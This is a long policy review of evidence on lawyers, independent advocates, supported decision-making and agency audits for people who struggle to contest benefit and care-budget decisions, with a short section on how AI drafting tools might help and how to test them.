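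It is hard to decide who needs a full lawyer. The New York programme originally planned three levels of help. It reserved lawyers for serious cases and counted a disability or difficulty communicating as a reason to assign one, while a tenant who was "articulate" and could deal with the system alone might get only a paralegal's help. Staff abandoned the levels because they could not reliably tell which cases needed a lawyer. In Boston, the students rated each caller's ability to help with the case after a phone interview. Adding the ratings to the analysis did not change the results, and Greiner and Pattanayak tentatively concluded that a phone interview may not reveal who would benefit from representation. Education did not predict who would benefit either. An agency that rations help by judging people's capacity should expect to misjudge it fairly often.

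### Helpers who are not lawyers, and simpler procedures

When Seron and colleagues asked legal aid lawyers what had made the difference, they listed four tasks: working out how much rent the tenant really owed, negotiating time to pay, pressing the welfare agency to issue missing or misdirected payments, and getting rent reduced when repairs were late. A trained paralegal could do much of this, and Seron and colleagues thought housing disputes were predictable enough for a paralegal to handle. But a paralegal could not argue for a tenant in court, and landlords may have settled because a lawyer was present. The trial was also meant to test paralegal help, but the different levels of help did not stay separate.

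Older studies of unemployment hearings found that union representatives, paralegals and law students got good results. Most of these studies compare people who had such a helper with people who did not, so they have the same selection problem as the studies of lawyers. The Boston trial is a better test of supervised students, though most of its callers won anyway. For people who need someone to notice the problem or stay in touch over months, an independent advocate may be more suitable than a student or a lawyer.

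Simpler procedures could reduce the need for any of these helpers. In the unemployment hearings, an official gathers the documents and the judge draws out the facts, much as tenBroek and Friendly wanted. The results are encouraging, since most claimants who were not offered the clinic's help still won. However, the study randomized only the offers of help and did not compare active judges with passive ones, so the benefit of an active judge remains an inference.

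An active judge also needs accurate answers. If a judge asks the woman with early dementia whether she cooks for herself, she will say yes, as she did to the assessor. Preparing her for the question may not help, as the case manager near Boston found with her clients. For people like her, an active hearing has to include asking someone else, such as a daughter or a home-care worker, and the official has to arrange that without being asked.

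### What the trials imply for AI tools

Software that drafts an appeal or explains a hearing could do some of the work that lawyers did in these trials. It could check the arithmetic of a rent claim, point out the deadline for requesting evidence, and produce a letter in minutes. In Boston, much of the delay probably came from the time students needed to investigate and prepare, so faster drafting might shorten it. Software would help little with tasks that depend on a person with some standing, such as persuading a landlord's lawyer in the hallway.

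A tool that users must open themselves would have the same intake problem as the clinic's phone line. They must already suspect an error, find the tool, describe their situation and recognise a bad answer. Go-Getters are the most likely to do this. If they use the tool and Regulars don't, it could raise the average success rate while widening the gap between people who can readily object and people who can't.

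A drafting tool also works with the facts it receives. Even a well-written appeal would support the decision the woman is trying to change if it repeated her claim that she still cooks. She would also find it hard to spot an invented legal rule or a misread deadline, which a lawyer or social worker using the same tool would be more likely to catch. This is a reason to build such tools for helpers, as Schmude and colleagues did for the social counsellors who challenge a fraud detection system.

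The trials of lawyers suggest how to test an AI tool. Researchers should randomise the offer among everyone who receives an adverse decision, including people who have not asked for help, and compare it with both a phone call from a person and no help. They should record who objected, missed the deadline or withdrew, because counting how many users liked their draft would leave out everyone who never opened the tool. Independent reviewers should check a sample of the original decisions in each group, so that the researchers can count corrected errors as well as successful appeals. To find out whether the tool reaches people with dementia or an intellectual disability, the trial would have to enrol enough of them to report their results separately, which none of the trials of lawyers did.

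## Evaluations of independent advocates

The lawyers in those trials helped people who had already come to court or phoned a clinic. An independent advocate can start earlier, by visiting people who have not complained and finding out what they want. Some people in England have a legal right to this help under three schemes.

| Scheme | Who qualifies | What the advocate helps with |
|---|---|---|
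| Mental capacity advocates (since 2007) | People who lack capacity for a decision and have nobody suitable to consult except paid staff | Long-term moves, serious medical treatment, and confinement in a care home or hospital; sometimes care reviews and protection from abuse |
| Mental health advocates (since 2009) | People detained in hospital or under compulsory treatment in the community | Understanding their rights and taking part in decisions about treatment |
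| Care Act advocates (since 2015) | People who have substantial difficulty taking part and nobody suitable to support them | Care assessments, plans and reviews, and protection from abuse |

The Care Act scheme is the closest match for the woman with early dementia, because it covers the assessment of her care needs. But the council need not appoint an advocate if her daughter is willing and able to support her, even if the daughter has never challenged an official. The fullest evidence concerns the two older schemes, in which doctors and social workers make the decisions.

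### What an advocate does in a case

*Making decisions*, the government's guide to mental capacity advocates, gives the example of Emma, a 40-year-old woman with high support needs who lived with her father until he died suddenly. She does not speak or sign, and someone had to decide where she would live. Her social worker referred her to an advocate. *The Seventh Year of the Independent Mental Capacity Advocacy (IMCA) Service* (Gordon, 2015) divides such a case into four stages.

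The advocate meets the client, reads her health and care records, and talks to staff and anyone else who knows her. The advocate then works out what the client would want, whether the officials have overlooked an option, and which option would restrict her least, and writes a report that the decision-maker must take into account but need not follow. If they still disagree, the advocate can use the complaints procedure or try to bring the matter before the Court of Protection, which deals with people who lack capacity.

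Emma's advocate met her but could not learn what she thought about moving. In such cases an advocate acts without instructions. In one method, the advocate asks the decision-maker how the proposal would improve or harm each of eight aspects of a good life. If a social worker had chosen a care home for Emma because it had a free room, they would have to explain, for instance, how she would keep seeing people she knows.

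An advocate's job overlaps with several others. A lawyer argues from the law and can represent someone at a hearing, but is unlikely to spend an afternoon learning how a client says no. Unlike an advocate, a guardian makes decisions in the person's place. A caseworker works for the agency and must respect its rules and budget. The difference is clearest when someone objects to being confined in a care home. According to Gordon, the advocate must pursue an appeal if the client wants one, even if the advocate thinks the home is good for the client.

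An advocate could do a lot to correct wrong facts in a computed care budget. An advocate who visited the woman's kitchen and talked to her home-care worker would probably learn that the woman no longer cooks. Asking the official to justify the decision is less promising if the official cannot change the computed level, as in Australia.

### Who gets an advocate when patients have to ask

In *The Right to Be Heard* (2012), Newbigging, Ridley and colleagues reviewed England's mental health advocacy service soon after it began. They held 11 focus groups to work out what a good service looks like. They then interviewed 214 people at eight sites, including 61 patients who had used an advocate and 29 who were entitled to one but had not. Most of the research team had used mental health services themselves. To estimate uptake, the team compared advocacy services' records with national detention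 figures.

Hospital staff had to tell patients about the service, but at most sites patients got an advocate only if they asked or staff referred them. Overall, fewer than half of eligible patients used an advocate, according to the team's later article, *'When you haven't got much of a voice'*. Among detained patients, uptake was 19 percent at an inner-city site (264 of 1,370) and 92 percent at a site that included a high-security hospital (210 of 228). At the other six sites, it was between 33 and 57 percent. Among people under compulsory treatment in the community, it ranged from zero to 55 percent. The researchers warn that the advocacy services' records were not always accurate.

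More than two-thirds of the patients who had not used an advocate did not know what the service was for, confused it with help with complaints, or did not know what it could do for them. One patient said it was ten days before she could look at the information she had received on admission. Staff generally explained low uptake as the patients' choice. Just over half of the professionals interviewed could not name the local service or an advocate, and some thought the service was only for patients who lacked capacity.

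Newbigging and colleagues found wide agreement that the people who most needed an advocate were the least likely to get one. They list people with dementia or learning disabilities, deaf people, children, people from ethnic minorities, people treated in the community, and people in hospitals far from home. An occupational therapist pointed out that someone who needs an advocate often "wouldn't have the capacity to contact them". Several professionals thought the service mostly went to articulate patients who knew how the system worked.

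This is some of the most direct support for the claim that people who struggle to object get less help doing so, but much of it is professional opinion. The advocacy services did not routinely record disability, so the study has no uptake rate for patients with dementia or learning disabilities. The figures on ethnicity are mixed, with uptake among minorities lower than expected at two sites. Eight recruited patients could not be interviewed because they lacked capacity to consent.

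The high-security hospital, where uptake was 92 percent, referred every patient automatically, but it had also admitted nobody new for a year, so its advocates had plenty of time to meet everyone. The study's other secure site, run by an independent company, reached only 33 percent, so a secure setting does not guarantee high uptake. The eight sites differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much automatic referral raised uptake.

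More encouragingly, the number of patients referred to an advocate was close to the number who used one. The researchers acknowledge that this could be a quirk of the records. If the pattern is real, most patients accepted help once they met someone who offered it, and the main obstacle was a lack of such contact.

In the earlier model, complaints corrected 25 of the 1,000 errors about people without help. Suppose an advocate raises a person's chance of objecting from 5 to 50 percent, an increase invented for this example, and leaves the chance of winning unchanged. The total would then rise to about 68 corrections if advocates reached 19 percent of the group, and to about 232 if they reached 92 percent. Even 68 would be too high if advocates mainly reach people who would have objected anyway, as some of the professionals suspected.

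### Opt-out advocacy in the Mental Health Act 2025

Newbigging and colleagues recommended that the government consider an opt-out system, and the *Mental Health Act 2025* adopts one for detained patients in England. Hospital managers will have to take practicable steps to give the advocacy service each patient's details. The service must then send an advocate to visit and, if possible, interview the patient. If the patient can decide whether she wants help, the advocate asks her. If she cannot, the advocate considers whether help would be in her best interests and, if so, the service must provide it.

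Under this system, a patient does not have to read a leaflet or persuade a nurse to get an advocate. The Act also extends advocacy to voluntary inpatients, but with less protection. The hospital must explain the service to them and notify the provider, but nobody has a duty to visit them, so a withdrawn or confused patient may still go without an advocate.

Parliament passed the Act in December 2025, but opt-out advocacy has not begun. A few other sections took effect on 18 February 2026, and there was no timetable for the rest, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources*. The UK Government's *Mental Health Bill* implementation paper had estimated that the full reforms would take about ten years, with the first major changes in 2027/28, but gave no date for advocacy. In April 2026 a minister said the priority for the year was to revise the code of practice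 (Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Act 2025* (2026)). Camden Council's *Guidance and resources about the Mental Health Act 2025* tells staff to keep following the old law until the new provisions start.

Courts and legislators elsewhere have also moved away from making patients ask. In Alberta, Canada, detained patients could get independent advice about their rights only on request. A judge ruled in 2019 that this was unconstitutional because patients should get the advice without asking, and an appeal court agreed (*A qualitative study of clinicians' perspectives on independent rights advice*). The Australian state of Victoria passed a law to offer a non-legal advocate to everyone under compulsory treatment (*Victoria, Australia, is getting a new Mental Health and Wellbeing Bill*). New Zealand passed a law in July 2026 that introduces independent advocacy in compulsory care, but it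 takes effect only after two years (New Zealand Government, *Biggest mental health law change in over 30 years*, 2026).

In Scotland, anyone with a mental disorder has a right to an advocate, whether or not a hospital has detained them and without a test of mental capacity. But *Supported Decision-Making and Paradigm Shifts* reports that advocacy services lack the money to meet demand, so they concentrate on people under compulsion. Someone living at home with a disputed care budget has the same right as a detained patient, but would probably get lower priority.

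### Whether officials refer people as the law requires

Except in an emergency, council or health staff must bring in a mental capacity advocate when their organisation proposes a long-term move or serious medical treatment for someone who qualifies, even if that person has not asked for one. Referral figures should therefore show whether a legal duty on officials can replace the person's own request.

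Gordon reports that advocates received 13,301 referrals in 2013–14. Dementia was the main impairment in 42 percent of them and a learning disability in 20 percent, so the scheme reaches people whom opt-in services tend to miss. But nobody counted how many people should have had an advocate, so there is no way to calculate how often officials followed the law. Gordon also reports concerns that the referral data were incomplete.

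The pattern of referrals still suggests that some people went without an advocate. About 40 percent of referrals concerned a change of accommodation, and only 16 percent concerned serious medical treatment. Even in hospitals, moves prompted more referrals than treatment did, and more referrals came from social workers than from healthcare staff. Gordon infers that hospitals were mostly calling advocates when they wanted to discharge someone. A patient without family could therefore have had an operation without an advocate, then been given one to discuss which care home she should go to.

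Referral rates also varied widely between councils. Local Government Lawyer reports differences that local populations cannot explain, which suggests that some councils followed the duty to refer less well than others. The official report for the previous year, *The Sixth Year of the Independent Mental Capacity Advocacy*, acknowledged that parts of the health and care sector still did not understand the duty. Wolverhampton Council said in *Independent Mental Capacity Advocacy (IMCA)* (2019), a reply to an information request, that it kept no record of how many referrals it had made for each type of decision. Without that record, a council would struggle to notice if its hospitals never referred anyone for treatment decisions.

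Community Care reported that the government had warned for the third time about low numbers of referrals to advocates in cases of suspected abuse or neglect. Low numbers here are weaker evidence of lawbreaking, because councils may appoint an advocate in these cases but do not have to.

The duty also depends on an official's judgment that the person has nobody suitable to consult. *Making decisions* describes a long-stay hospital patient whose file named his mother as next of kin. His care manager referred him after finding that his mother was ill and had not been in contact with him for two years. A busier care manager might not have checked beyond the file, and the patient could not have pointed out the mistake.

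An agency could make referrals more reliable by programming its system to notify an advocacy service whenever it is about to cut the budget of someone with a recorded cognitive disability. This would be cheap, and nobody would have to remember to make the referral. It would miss people whose disability is not on file, much as the Robodebt flags did. Gordon notes that only about half of people with dementia had a diagnosis at the time.

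### Objections to relying on advocates

An advocate may end up presenting her own views instead of the client's. This is a serious worry when the client cannot give instructions, because the advocate has to decide which questions to ask and what the client's past habits suggest about a new choice. The English guidance tells advocates to ask questions and not give their own opinions. This limits their influence but does not remove it, since asking about safety can lead to a different decision than asking about friendship.

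Caution can also harm clients. Newbigging and colleagues found that many mental health advocates were uncomfortable acting without instructions and rarely did so, which left a gap in advocacy for older people with dementia. An advocate who sometimes misreads a client may still be better for her than one who stays away, as long as the advocate's report distinguishes what the client said from what the advocate inferred.

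Following a client's instructions can also leave an error in place. The woman with early dementia might tell her advocate that she manages perfectly well and wants no fuss. If the advocate only repeats this, the budget will stay wrong. The advocate can avoid this by separating her wishes from the facts. She may want to stay in her own house and keep the same carer, and the advocate can argue for that while asking the agency to check whether she really cooks. If she understands the consequences and still refuses more help, the advocate should respect her refusal.

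Critics can also point out that advocates depend on public bodies for money. Their employers are separate from the NHS and the councils, but councils award the contracts. For a detained patient this is tolerable, because the hospital makes the decision and the council pays the advocate. When the decision is about a care budget, the council may both make it and pay the advocate. Newbigging and colleagues found that some private hospitals commissioned their own advocates, which they called clearly inappropriate, though it did get patients an advocate. Idaho Medicaid proposed to go further by assigning its own employees to people without a representative.

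The English study offers little evidence that funding had made advocates timid. One psychiatrist complained that advocates pressed for patients to have leave after doctors had explained that it was impossible, but a few patients felt that advocacy had helped to maintain the status quo. These complaints do not show whether advocates avoid challenges that might upset a funder. Longer contracts, awarded by a body that does not make the disputed decisions, would reduce the temptation to avoid them.

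The third difficulty is specific to software. An advocate can notice a wrong answer on an assessment form, but she is no more able than her client to find an error in the code or an unrepresentative set of past records. A legal right to see the file may not help much. England's mental health advocates had a right of access to patients' records, but *The Right to Be Heard* found that they had rarely used it at any site. Even complete records would show what went into a formula, not whether it was sound.

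Advocates can help without becoming programmers because they see many clients. They may notice that several people with the same condition have lost hours in the same month, and they can pass the cases to a lawyer or a regulator. In the United States, federal law funds a protection and advocacy agency in every state, which can investigate abuse of disabled people and go to court for them. If an advocate has no colleagues who can do this work, the agency that uses the software would have to provide an expert or an explanation she can use. The Idaho judge's idea of independent assessors trained in the scoring manual would have met part of this need.

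The shortage of advocates is the hardest problem to solve. Newbigging and colleagues estimated that 50,000 people a year qualified for a mental health advocate, compared with an original estimate of 42,000. They judged the funding inadequate and concluded that the service coped only because some patients did not use it or staff controlled who did. Advocates had an average of 25 cases each, but caseloads ranged from 8 to 55, with no clear reason except funding. If an opt-out system doubled uptake and nobody hired more advocates, the average would rise to 50, close to the highest caseload in the study.

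The law firm Bevan Brittan, in its guide *Mental Health Act 2025*, expects more referrals under the new system and advises councils to review their capacity before it starts. Demand can also rise for reasons outside an advocacy service's control, as it did for Australian aged-care advocates in 2026. If money is short, an agency could reserve visits for people who have lost support and have nobody to help them, and phone the others. Helping whoever calls first is simpler, but it misses people who cannot easily ask for help, whom opt-out advocacy is meant to reach.

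### What advocates change

Patients in the English study were mostly satisfied with their advocates. They valued having someone on their side, and some said that staff listened more or behaved better when an advocate was present. Fewer could name a change in their treatment or detention. One patient said of the advocate's work, "It's not changed anything that's happening here at all", but added that people now treated him as a human being. Being treated this way matters in itself, particularly to someone held against his will, but it is not evidence that advocates get wrong decisions corrected.

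The researchers also read the notes of 20 patients and judged that an advocate might sometimes have changed a decision about leave or medication. The advocacy services routinely measured satisfaction but less often recorded results. *Making decisions*, drawing on a University of Cambridge evaluation of the pilot schemes, lists faster and more confident decisions among the benefits of mental capacity advocates, but these are benefits to officials, and faster decisions can still be wrong.

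Newbigging and colleagues summarise a 2000 Australian study by Rosenman and colleagues, which found that detained patients who had a more personal form of advocacy were less likely to be detained again and more likely to attend aftercare than patients with standard statutory advocacy. The study did not compare either kind of advocacy with none. It also used a case–control design, and the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the results.

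Comparing English patients who used an advocate with those who did not would have the same selection problem as the early studies of lawyers. Articulate patients may be the most likely to ask for one, and staff may refer those in the most trouble.

The change to opt-out advocacy is a chance to evaluate advocates properly. The UK Government plans an independent evaluation of the Mental Health Act reforms and wants it to consider whether people of different ages, ethnic groups and disabilities have equal access to the new safeguards. If some hospitals, chosen at random, started automatic visits a year before the others, researchers could compare how many patients challenged a decision and how many decisions changed. They would need separate results for patients who could not instruct an advocate. An agency that computes care budgets could run a similar trial by sending advocates to a random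 selection of people whose budgets it has cut.

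## Studies of supported decision-making

In supported decision-making, a person decides for herself whether to object, with help from a supporter, usually one she has chosen. This differs from independent advocacy, in which an advocate can put a case to officials on her behalf. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities made supported decision-making influential. Most studies of the practice concern medical treatment, money and daily life, so they offer only indirect evidence about challenging an agency.

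### What the UN convention requires

Article 12 of the convention gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others and obliges states to provide the support they need to exercise it. Article 13 gives them equal access to justice. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the expert body that monitors the convention, set out its interpretation in *General comment No. 1* (2014).

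The committee divides legal capacity into holding rights and acting on them. For instance, a law may allow a disabled woman to own a house but not recognise her decision to sell it. Similarly, she could have a right to appeal against a care budget while the agency refuses to accept an appeal form she has signed.

States commonly take away someone's power to act because of a diagnosis, because others think her decision is a bad one, or because she has failed a test of her ability to understand and weigh information. The committee rejects all three reasons. It objects to the tests because they discriminate against disabled people and rest on the assumption that an assessor can accurately judge how someone's mind works.

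A state may refuse a particular adjustment, such as providing a personal assistant, if it would be a disproportionate burden. The committee allows no such exception for support in exercising legal capacity, whatever it costs the state, and wants that support to be free or nearly free for the people who use it.

### Whether anyone may decide for someone else

The committee wants states to abolish substitute decision-making, in which another person decides, and does not accept guardianship as a fallback alongside a new system of support. Its original definition listed three features joined by "and": someone loses legal capacity, even for a single decision; others can appoint a decision-maker against her will; and the decision-maker follows her supposed best interests instead of her wishes. The committee's *General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum* (2018) changed "and" to "or", so any one of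 these is now enough. A guardian who follows a woman's wishes still counts as a substitute decision-maker if a court could appoint him against her will.

Many governments still allow substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides for the person. Australia's federal, state and territory governments said in 2024 that it should remain as a last resort, according to the Australian Government's *Disability Royal Commission Progress Report 2025*. *Support for decision-making guidance in England*, a review of 40 guidance resources, found that they mostly treat support as a way to help someone meet the legal standard of mental capacity. If the person still does not meet that standard, someone else can decide for them.

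*Diversity, dignity, equity and best practice*, written for Australia's Disability Royal Commission, a public inquiry, proposes a middle position. Its researchers first spoke to 77 people, including people with cognitive disabilities, relatives and advocates. Under its framework, a supporter helps the person understand and manage a risk. If she cannot understand it even with support, an authorised person may decide for her, but only in very limited circumstances. The committee has kept to its own view. In 2025 it advised North Korea to abolish "all forms of substituted decision-making", in advice compiled by the International Disability Alliance (2025).

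One argument for the committee's position is that officials will use a fallback more often than they should. *The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities and Social Work*, a review of the convention's influence, describes a study in which Harding and Taşcıoğlu interviewed 46 people in England and Wales, including professionals, supporters and people who used services. They found that professionals tended to support people's everyday decisions but went back to best interests for complex ones, even though the law presumes capacity for those too. An appeal against a computed budget is complex, so people who need support with one may well not get it.

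Critics argue that some people cannot form or express a view about a budget, however good the support. The committee says that others should then follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences". This is a different standard from best interests, but another person still has to apply it.

The committee seems right that people who fail a test should still be able to object, and its critics seem right that somebody must occasionally act without instructions. The disagreement matters less for an appeal than for surgery, because an appeal usually leaves the person's options open, while an operation may remove them permanently.

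### A budget cut, step by step

Suppose Daniel, a 34-year-old man with an intellectual disability, gets 28 hours of help a week. Software reduces this to 20, and he has four weeks to object.

He first chooses a supporter. He could ask his sister, but he picks Maria, his former teacher, who knows that he says yes when he is nervous. *Development of an evidence-based practice framework to guide decision making support* (2018), by researchers at La Trobe University in Australia, describes a seven-step framework that also starts with "knowing the person".

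The letter gives the new budget as a yearly sum, which means nothing to Daniel. Maria draws his week with a picture for each visit and crosses out eight hours. She explains that he can accept the cut, ask for a review, or talk to an advocate before deciding.

Next she asks him to tell her what will happen if they do nothing, because a nod wouldn't show that he has understood. He says that someone will phone him, so she explains it again. When they look at the recorded answers together, Daniel notices that the assessor wrote that he takes the bus alone, when someone always goes with him.

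Maria writes down what Daniel wants in his own words. He wants to keep swimming on Thursdays, doesn't mind losing a cleaning visit, and wants the agency to look again. She would rather he kept the cleaning visit, but she leaves that out. Daniel then phones the agency with Maria beside him. The agency has to accept this as his objection, even if she repeats some of his words for the official.

Daniel has made and communicated a decision, which is all that supported decision-making strictly requires. He still needs evidence that he can't travel alone, and someone has to chase the agency for a reply. Maria may be willing to do this, but it takes different skills and a lot more time. Neither of them could tell whether the formula itself was wrong.

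Suppose Daniel does not speak and nobody has found a way to ask him about his budget. The committee requires significant efforts to learn his wishes before anyone interprets them. Maria might try pictures on different days and talk to the people who best understand his signals. If that fails, she can point out that he has gone swimming every Thursday for nine years and gets upset when the pool is closed. Someone deciding in his best interests might prefer a day centre because it is safer. The plans differ, but either approach gives Maria a reason to ask for a review.

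The choice is harder if a review could cut Daniel's budget further, as a replacement assessment could under Australia's upcoming rules. His nine years of swimming show that he enjoys it, but not whether he would risk his remaining hours to get back the hours he lost.

### Help with being heard

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says that Article 12 guarantees support for testifying in administrative proceedings as well as in court. Its examples include video testimony, sign language interpreters and recognition of other ways of communicating. It also wants judges trained to respect disabled people's legal capacity.

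Some courts also use intermediaries, communication specialists who advise the court on how to question a particular person and step in if a question is confusing. At Daniel's hearing, someone might ask, "You don't need any help with the bus, do you?" An intermediary would suggest asking instead who goes with him on the bus and what that person does.

The case manager near Boston found that clients she had prepared still misunderstood questions, which is a reason to change the questions instead. Her account shows why an intermediary might be useful, but not how often one would change the result.

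Even a good intermediary at hearings would help few people, because hardly any NDIS tribunal cases reach a full hearing. Far more people have to answer an assessor's questions or negotiate a settlement, where a confusing question can do just as much damage.

### Small pilots and missing groups

South Australia ran an early trial from 2010 to 2012 for people with a brain injury, stroke, intellectual disability or neurological condition. Each person nominated one or more supporters, and a "monitor" helped with the process and watched for problems, according to the state's Office of the Public Advocate (2024). The state's health complaints commissioner paid for a later project and hoped two independent evaluations would help it continue. The project ended in August 2015, according to the commissioner's page on the *Supported Decision Making Project*.

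*Delivering decision making support to people with cognitive disability* (Bigby, Douglas and colleagues, 2017) reviewed six Australian pilots from 2010 to 2015. The La Trobe article reports that each involved between 6 and 36 pairs of a decision-maker and a supporter, or at most 186 pairs in all. Most of the decision-makers had mild intellectual disabilities, and most supporters were unpaid and already knew them. The pilots had some good results, but the evaluations were not rigorous enough to show whether training the supporters had worked.

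The pilots also measured things other than error correction. WestWood Spice's *Supported Decision Making Pilot evaluation* (2015), from New South Wales, covered everyday, medical and financial decisions and asked people whether they thought they made good decisions. Someone could become much more confident by these measures without getting an error in their care budget corrected.

Few rigorous studies have examined supported decision-making for people with intellectual disabilities or brain injuries. A review the La Trobe researchers completed in 2014 found 54 papers, few of them large or rigorous. A later systematic review by Casey and colleagues (2023) concluded that the use of supported decision-making needs further exploration. In 2018 the La Trobe researchers were running two randomised trials, one for supporters of people with intellectual disabilities and one for supporters of people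 with brain injuries. Some supporters received training straight away and others waited. This design can show whether training improves support, but not what difference a supporter would make to someone who has none.

Mental health care has many more trials. *Supported decision‐making interventions in mental healthcare* (Francis, Johnson and Wilson, 2024) reviewed 140 articles published from 2008 to October 2023 and counted 40 studies of interventions that had reached randomised trials. But in most of the research, patients and clinicians made the final decision together. Support for the patient's own decision was "relatively little studied", and the review excluded people with dementia or intellectual disabilities, so the 40 trials provide little evidence about Daniel.

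In a companion article, Francis, Hazelton and Wilson (2024) report that one controlled study found a better quality of life among people who had help planning their treatment, while six found no significant difference. Two controlled studies found greater empowerment with this help, and one found no significant difference. Most of the studies were small, and several had trouble delivering the help as planned.

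Advance planning is the most promising part of this research for people whose illness fluctuates. The first review found 17 articles on joint crisis plans and 17 on psychiatric advance directives that patients had help completing. Both set out what a patient wants to happen if she becomes too ill to say. In one study, only 9 of 285 people felt too unwell to complete a plan. During a good month, a woman with severe mental illness could name a friend in the same way, who may open her post and object to any cut. Trials of treatment plans don't show whether an agency would respect such an instruction.

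The gaps in the evidence are largest for the people who may need support most. The La Trobe framework is for broadly stable conditions, which do not include dementia. The La Trobe review left out studies of children, and the two mental health articles covered only adults. Despite these gaps, nearly 40 US states recognise supported decision-making in law, according to *The School-to-Guardian Pipeline* (2026). In California, the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research's *More online resources needed for Californians with disabilities* (2025) found few resources designed for people with dementia or serious mental illness.

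### A pilot that dealt with an agency

Australia's Decision Support Pilot offers better evidence about contesting decisions, because its clients had to deal with the agency that runs the NDIS. From October 2018 to June 2023, the pilot helped adults up to 65 who had limited decision-making capacity and no suitable relative or friend to support them. An advocacy organisation in each state and territory provided the support. Deloitte's *Evaluation of the Decision Support Pilot* (2023) covers 1,209 cases, of which 77 percent met the entry criteria.

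About two-thirds of the clients wanted to get into the scheme. Among eligible clients in this group, 53 percent were accepted and 25 percent were refused. Another 19 percent had their applications cancelled, usually because they withdrew them, and the rest were still waiting. The evaluation's headline success rate of 70 percent leaves out the cancelled and unfinished applications. Some people withdrew because they found gathering the evidence overwhelming, even with an advocate's help.

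In a comparison group of other applicants, 65 percent were accepted. Deloitte warns against using this as a baseline, because those people had applied on their own or, probably, with help from relatives. Its interviews with advocates suggest that most of the pilot's clients would never have applied without it. If so, the pilot's main achievement was getting people to apply at all. The advocates had an interest in the pilot's success, but their examples are persuasive. One advocate visited a boarding house and met a resident with no diagnosis, who later received a package worth $200,000.

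The pilot provides much less evidence about appeals, because when clients wanted to appeal, advocates normally referred them to another programme. A client might therefore have spent months learning to trust an advocate and then had to start again with someone new.

Two of Deloitte's case studies show why support with appeals matters. A client with a brain injury had been refused access in 2018 and missed the time limit for a review because they did not understand their right to appeal, and their spouse was also confused by the process. An advocate later helped with a fresh application. Another client had asked for a review to get more funding and was considering also reporting a change in circumstances. An advocate explained that reporting the change would cancel the review, and the client decided to continue with the review unless there was enough evidence for the other request. Without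 that advice, the client might have ended the review by accident.

This kind of help cost an average of $1,863 a case. Even the New South Wales organisation, which spent the fewest hours, averaged 12 a case, about as long as the Massachusetts lawyers spent on full representation in an eviction. Clients in remote areas received fewer hours than others.

The government ended the pilot partly because the NDIS agency had developed its own policy on supported decision-making. Better practice inside the agency could reach far more people than eight small organisations could. But clients and advocates valued the pilot's independence, because some clients distrusted government agencies. Training staff may also have less effect than hoped. Francis and colleagues describe a study in which more than 40 percent of clinicians trained to share power with patients still thought they should have more power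 than the patient.

### Supporters with too much influence

A supporter who explains the choices can also steer the decision. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities treats influence as undue when the relationship shows signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. Organisations in the Australian pilot met people whose only informal supporter was abusing them. The organisations worried that a strict reading of the entry rules would exclude these people because they already had "support".

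Well-meant influence is harder to judge. For *Care and choice architecture*, Demic, van den Breemer and colleagues (2024) interviewed relatives of Norwegian adults with intellectual disabilities who lived in municipal housing. The researchers argue that support sometimes requires relatives to arrange choices carefully around what the person prefers. Maria did this when she turned a yearly sum into pictures of visits. If she had drawn only the visits she thought important, Daniel might have decided differently, even though she had not threatened him or lied to him.

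Some supporters have a financial reason to encourage an appeal. A company that provides Daniel's care loses income when his budget falls, so its staff may encourage him to appeal. An appeal could correct a real error, but the staff might argue for the company's services instead of the swimming he wants. A relative who would like him to move into a group home may tell him that an appeal is hopeless.

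The Disability Royal Commission research calls for ways to complain about supporters, and the UN committee wants other people to be able to challenge a supporter who ignores the person's wishes. These are the usual safeguards, but someone who can't object to a budget will probably also struggle to complain about the supporter who reads her letters to her. South Australia's monitor is a better model because the monitor is involved from the start. An agency could also have an official speak to Daniel without Maria, if he is comfortable with that, before it accepts that he has dropped an appeal.

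### People without a supporter, and people who decide not to object

The UN committee says that states must help create support for isolated people. Most of the early Australian pilots worked with people who already had someone to support them. The Decision Support Pilot worked with isolated people, and its advocates found that trust could take a long time to build. An appeal deadline of a few weeks may be too short for that, so an isolated person needs to meet a supporter before the decision letter arrives. Many of the pilot's clients came back later with a different problem because the advocate was the only adviser they trusted.

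The pilot also had waiting lists, although the organisations did not advertise it. They relied on people they already knew and on referrals, and 21 percent of clients referred themselves. Some interviewees feared that people unknown to any service had no way of finding the pilot. The Deloitte evaluation recommends visiting boarding houses, disability accommodation and prisons, which would help these people.

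Under supported decision-making, the individual still has to get an error corrected. Daniel might understand his letter perfectly and decide that he can't face a review. Maria should respect that, and the committee insists on people's right to take risks and make mistakes. But the agency would still wrongly have him on record as taking the bus alone. With Daniel's permission, Maria should be able to report the wrong answer without starting an appeal, and the agency should then have to check it and recalculate his budget.

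## Audits and corrections that need no complaint

Maria can report the mistake about Daniel's bus journeys because she has gone through the recorded answers with him. If nobody does that for someone, a mistake stays on file unless the agency looks for it. To put its errors right without waiting for a claim, an agency has to measure how often it is wrong, find the people it has wronged, and pay them or correct their records. Doing one of these doesn't accomplish the others. Britain's benefits department, DWP, has estimated its errors in much the same way since 2005–06, but fraud and error in 2025–26 were again large enough for auditors to qualify its accounts for the 38th year, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026).

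### Sampling payments and refusals

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps Americans with low incomes buy food. Each month, the states that run it check a selection of household files to see whether they paid the right amount. They review about 50,000 cases a year, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) then reviews roughly half of those again, according to Fox 5 New York. The second review is useful because states have a reason to be lenient when they check their own payments.

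USDA uses the reviews to calculate a payment error rate, which is the sum of overpayments and underpayments. *Do states accurately determine eligibility and benefits?*, leppekja's personal dashboard of the official figures, lists Maryland's fiscal 2024 rate as 13.64 percent, with 8.85 percent in overpayments and 4.79 percent in underpayments. Grocery Dive reported a national rate of 10.62 percent for 2025.

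These are shares of dollars, not of households. Suppose 100 households are each due $200. If a state overpays five of them by $100 and underpays another five by $60, a tenth of the households get the wrong amount, but the error rate is only about 4 percent. (SNAP also disregards small errors. The threshold in 2025 was $57.)

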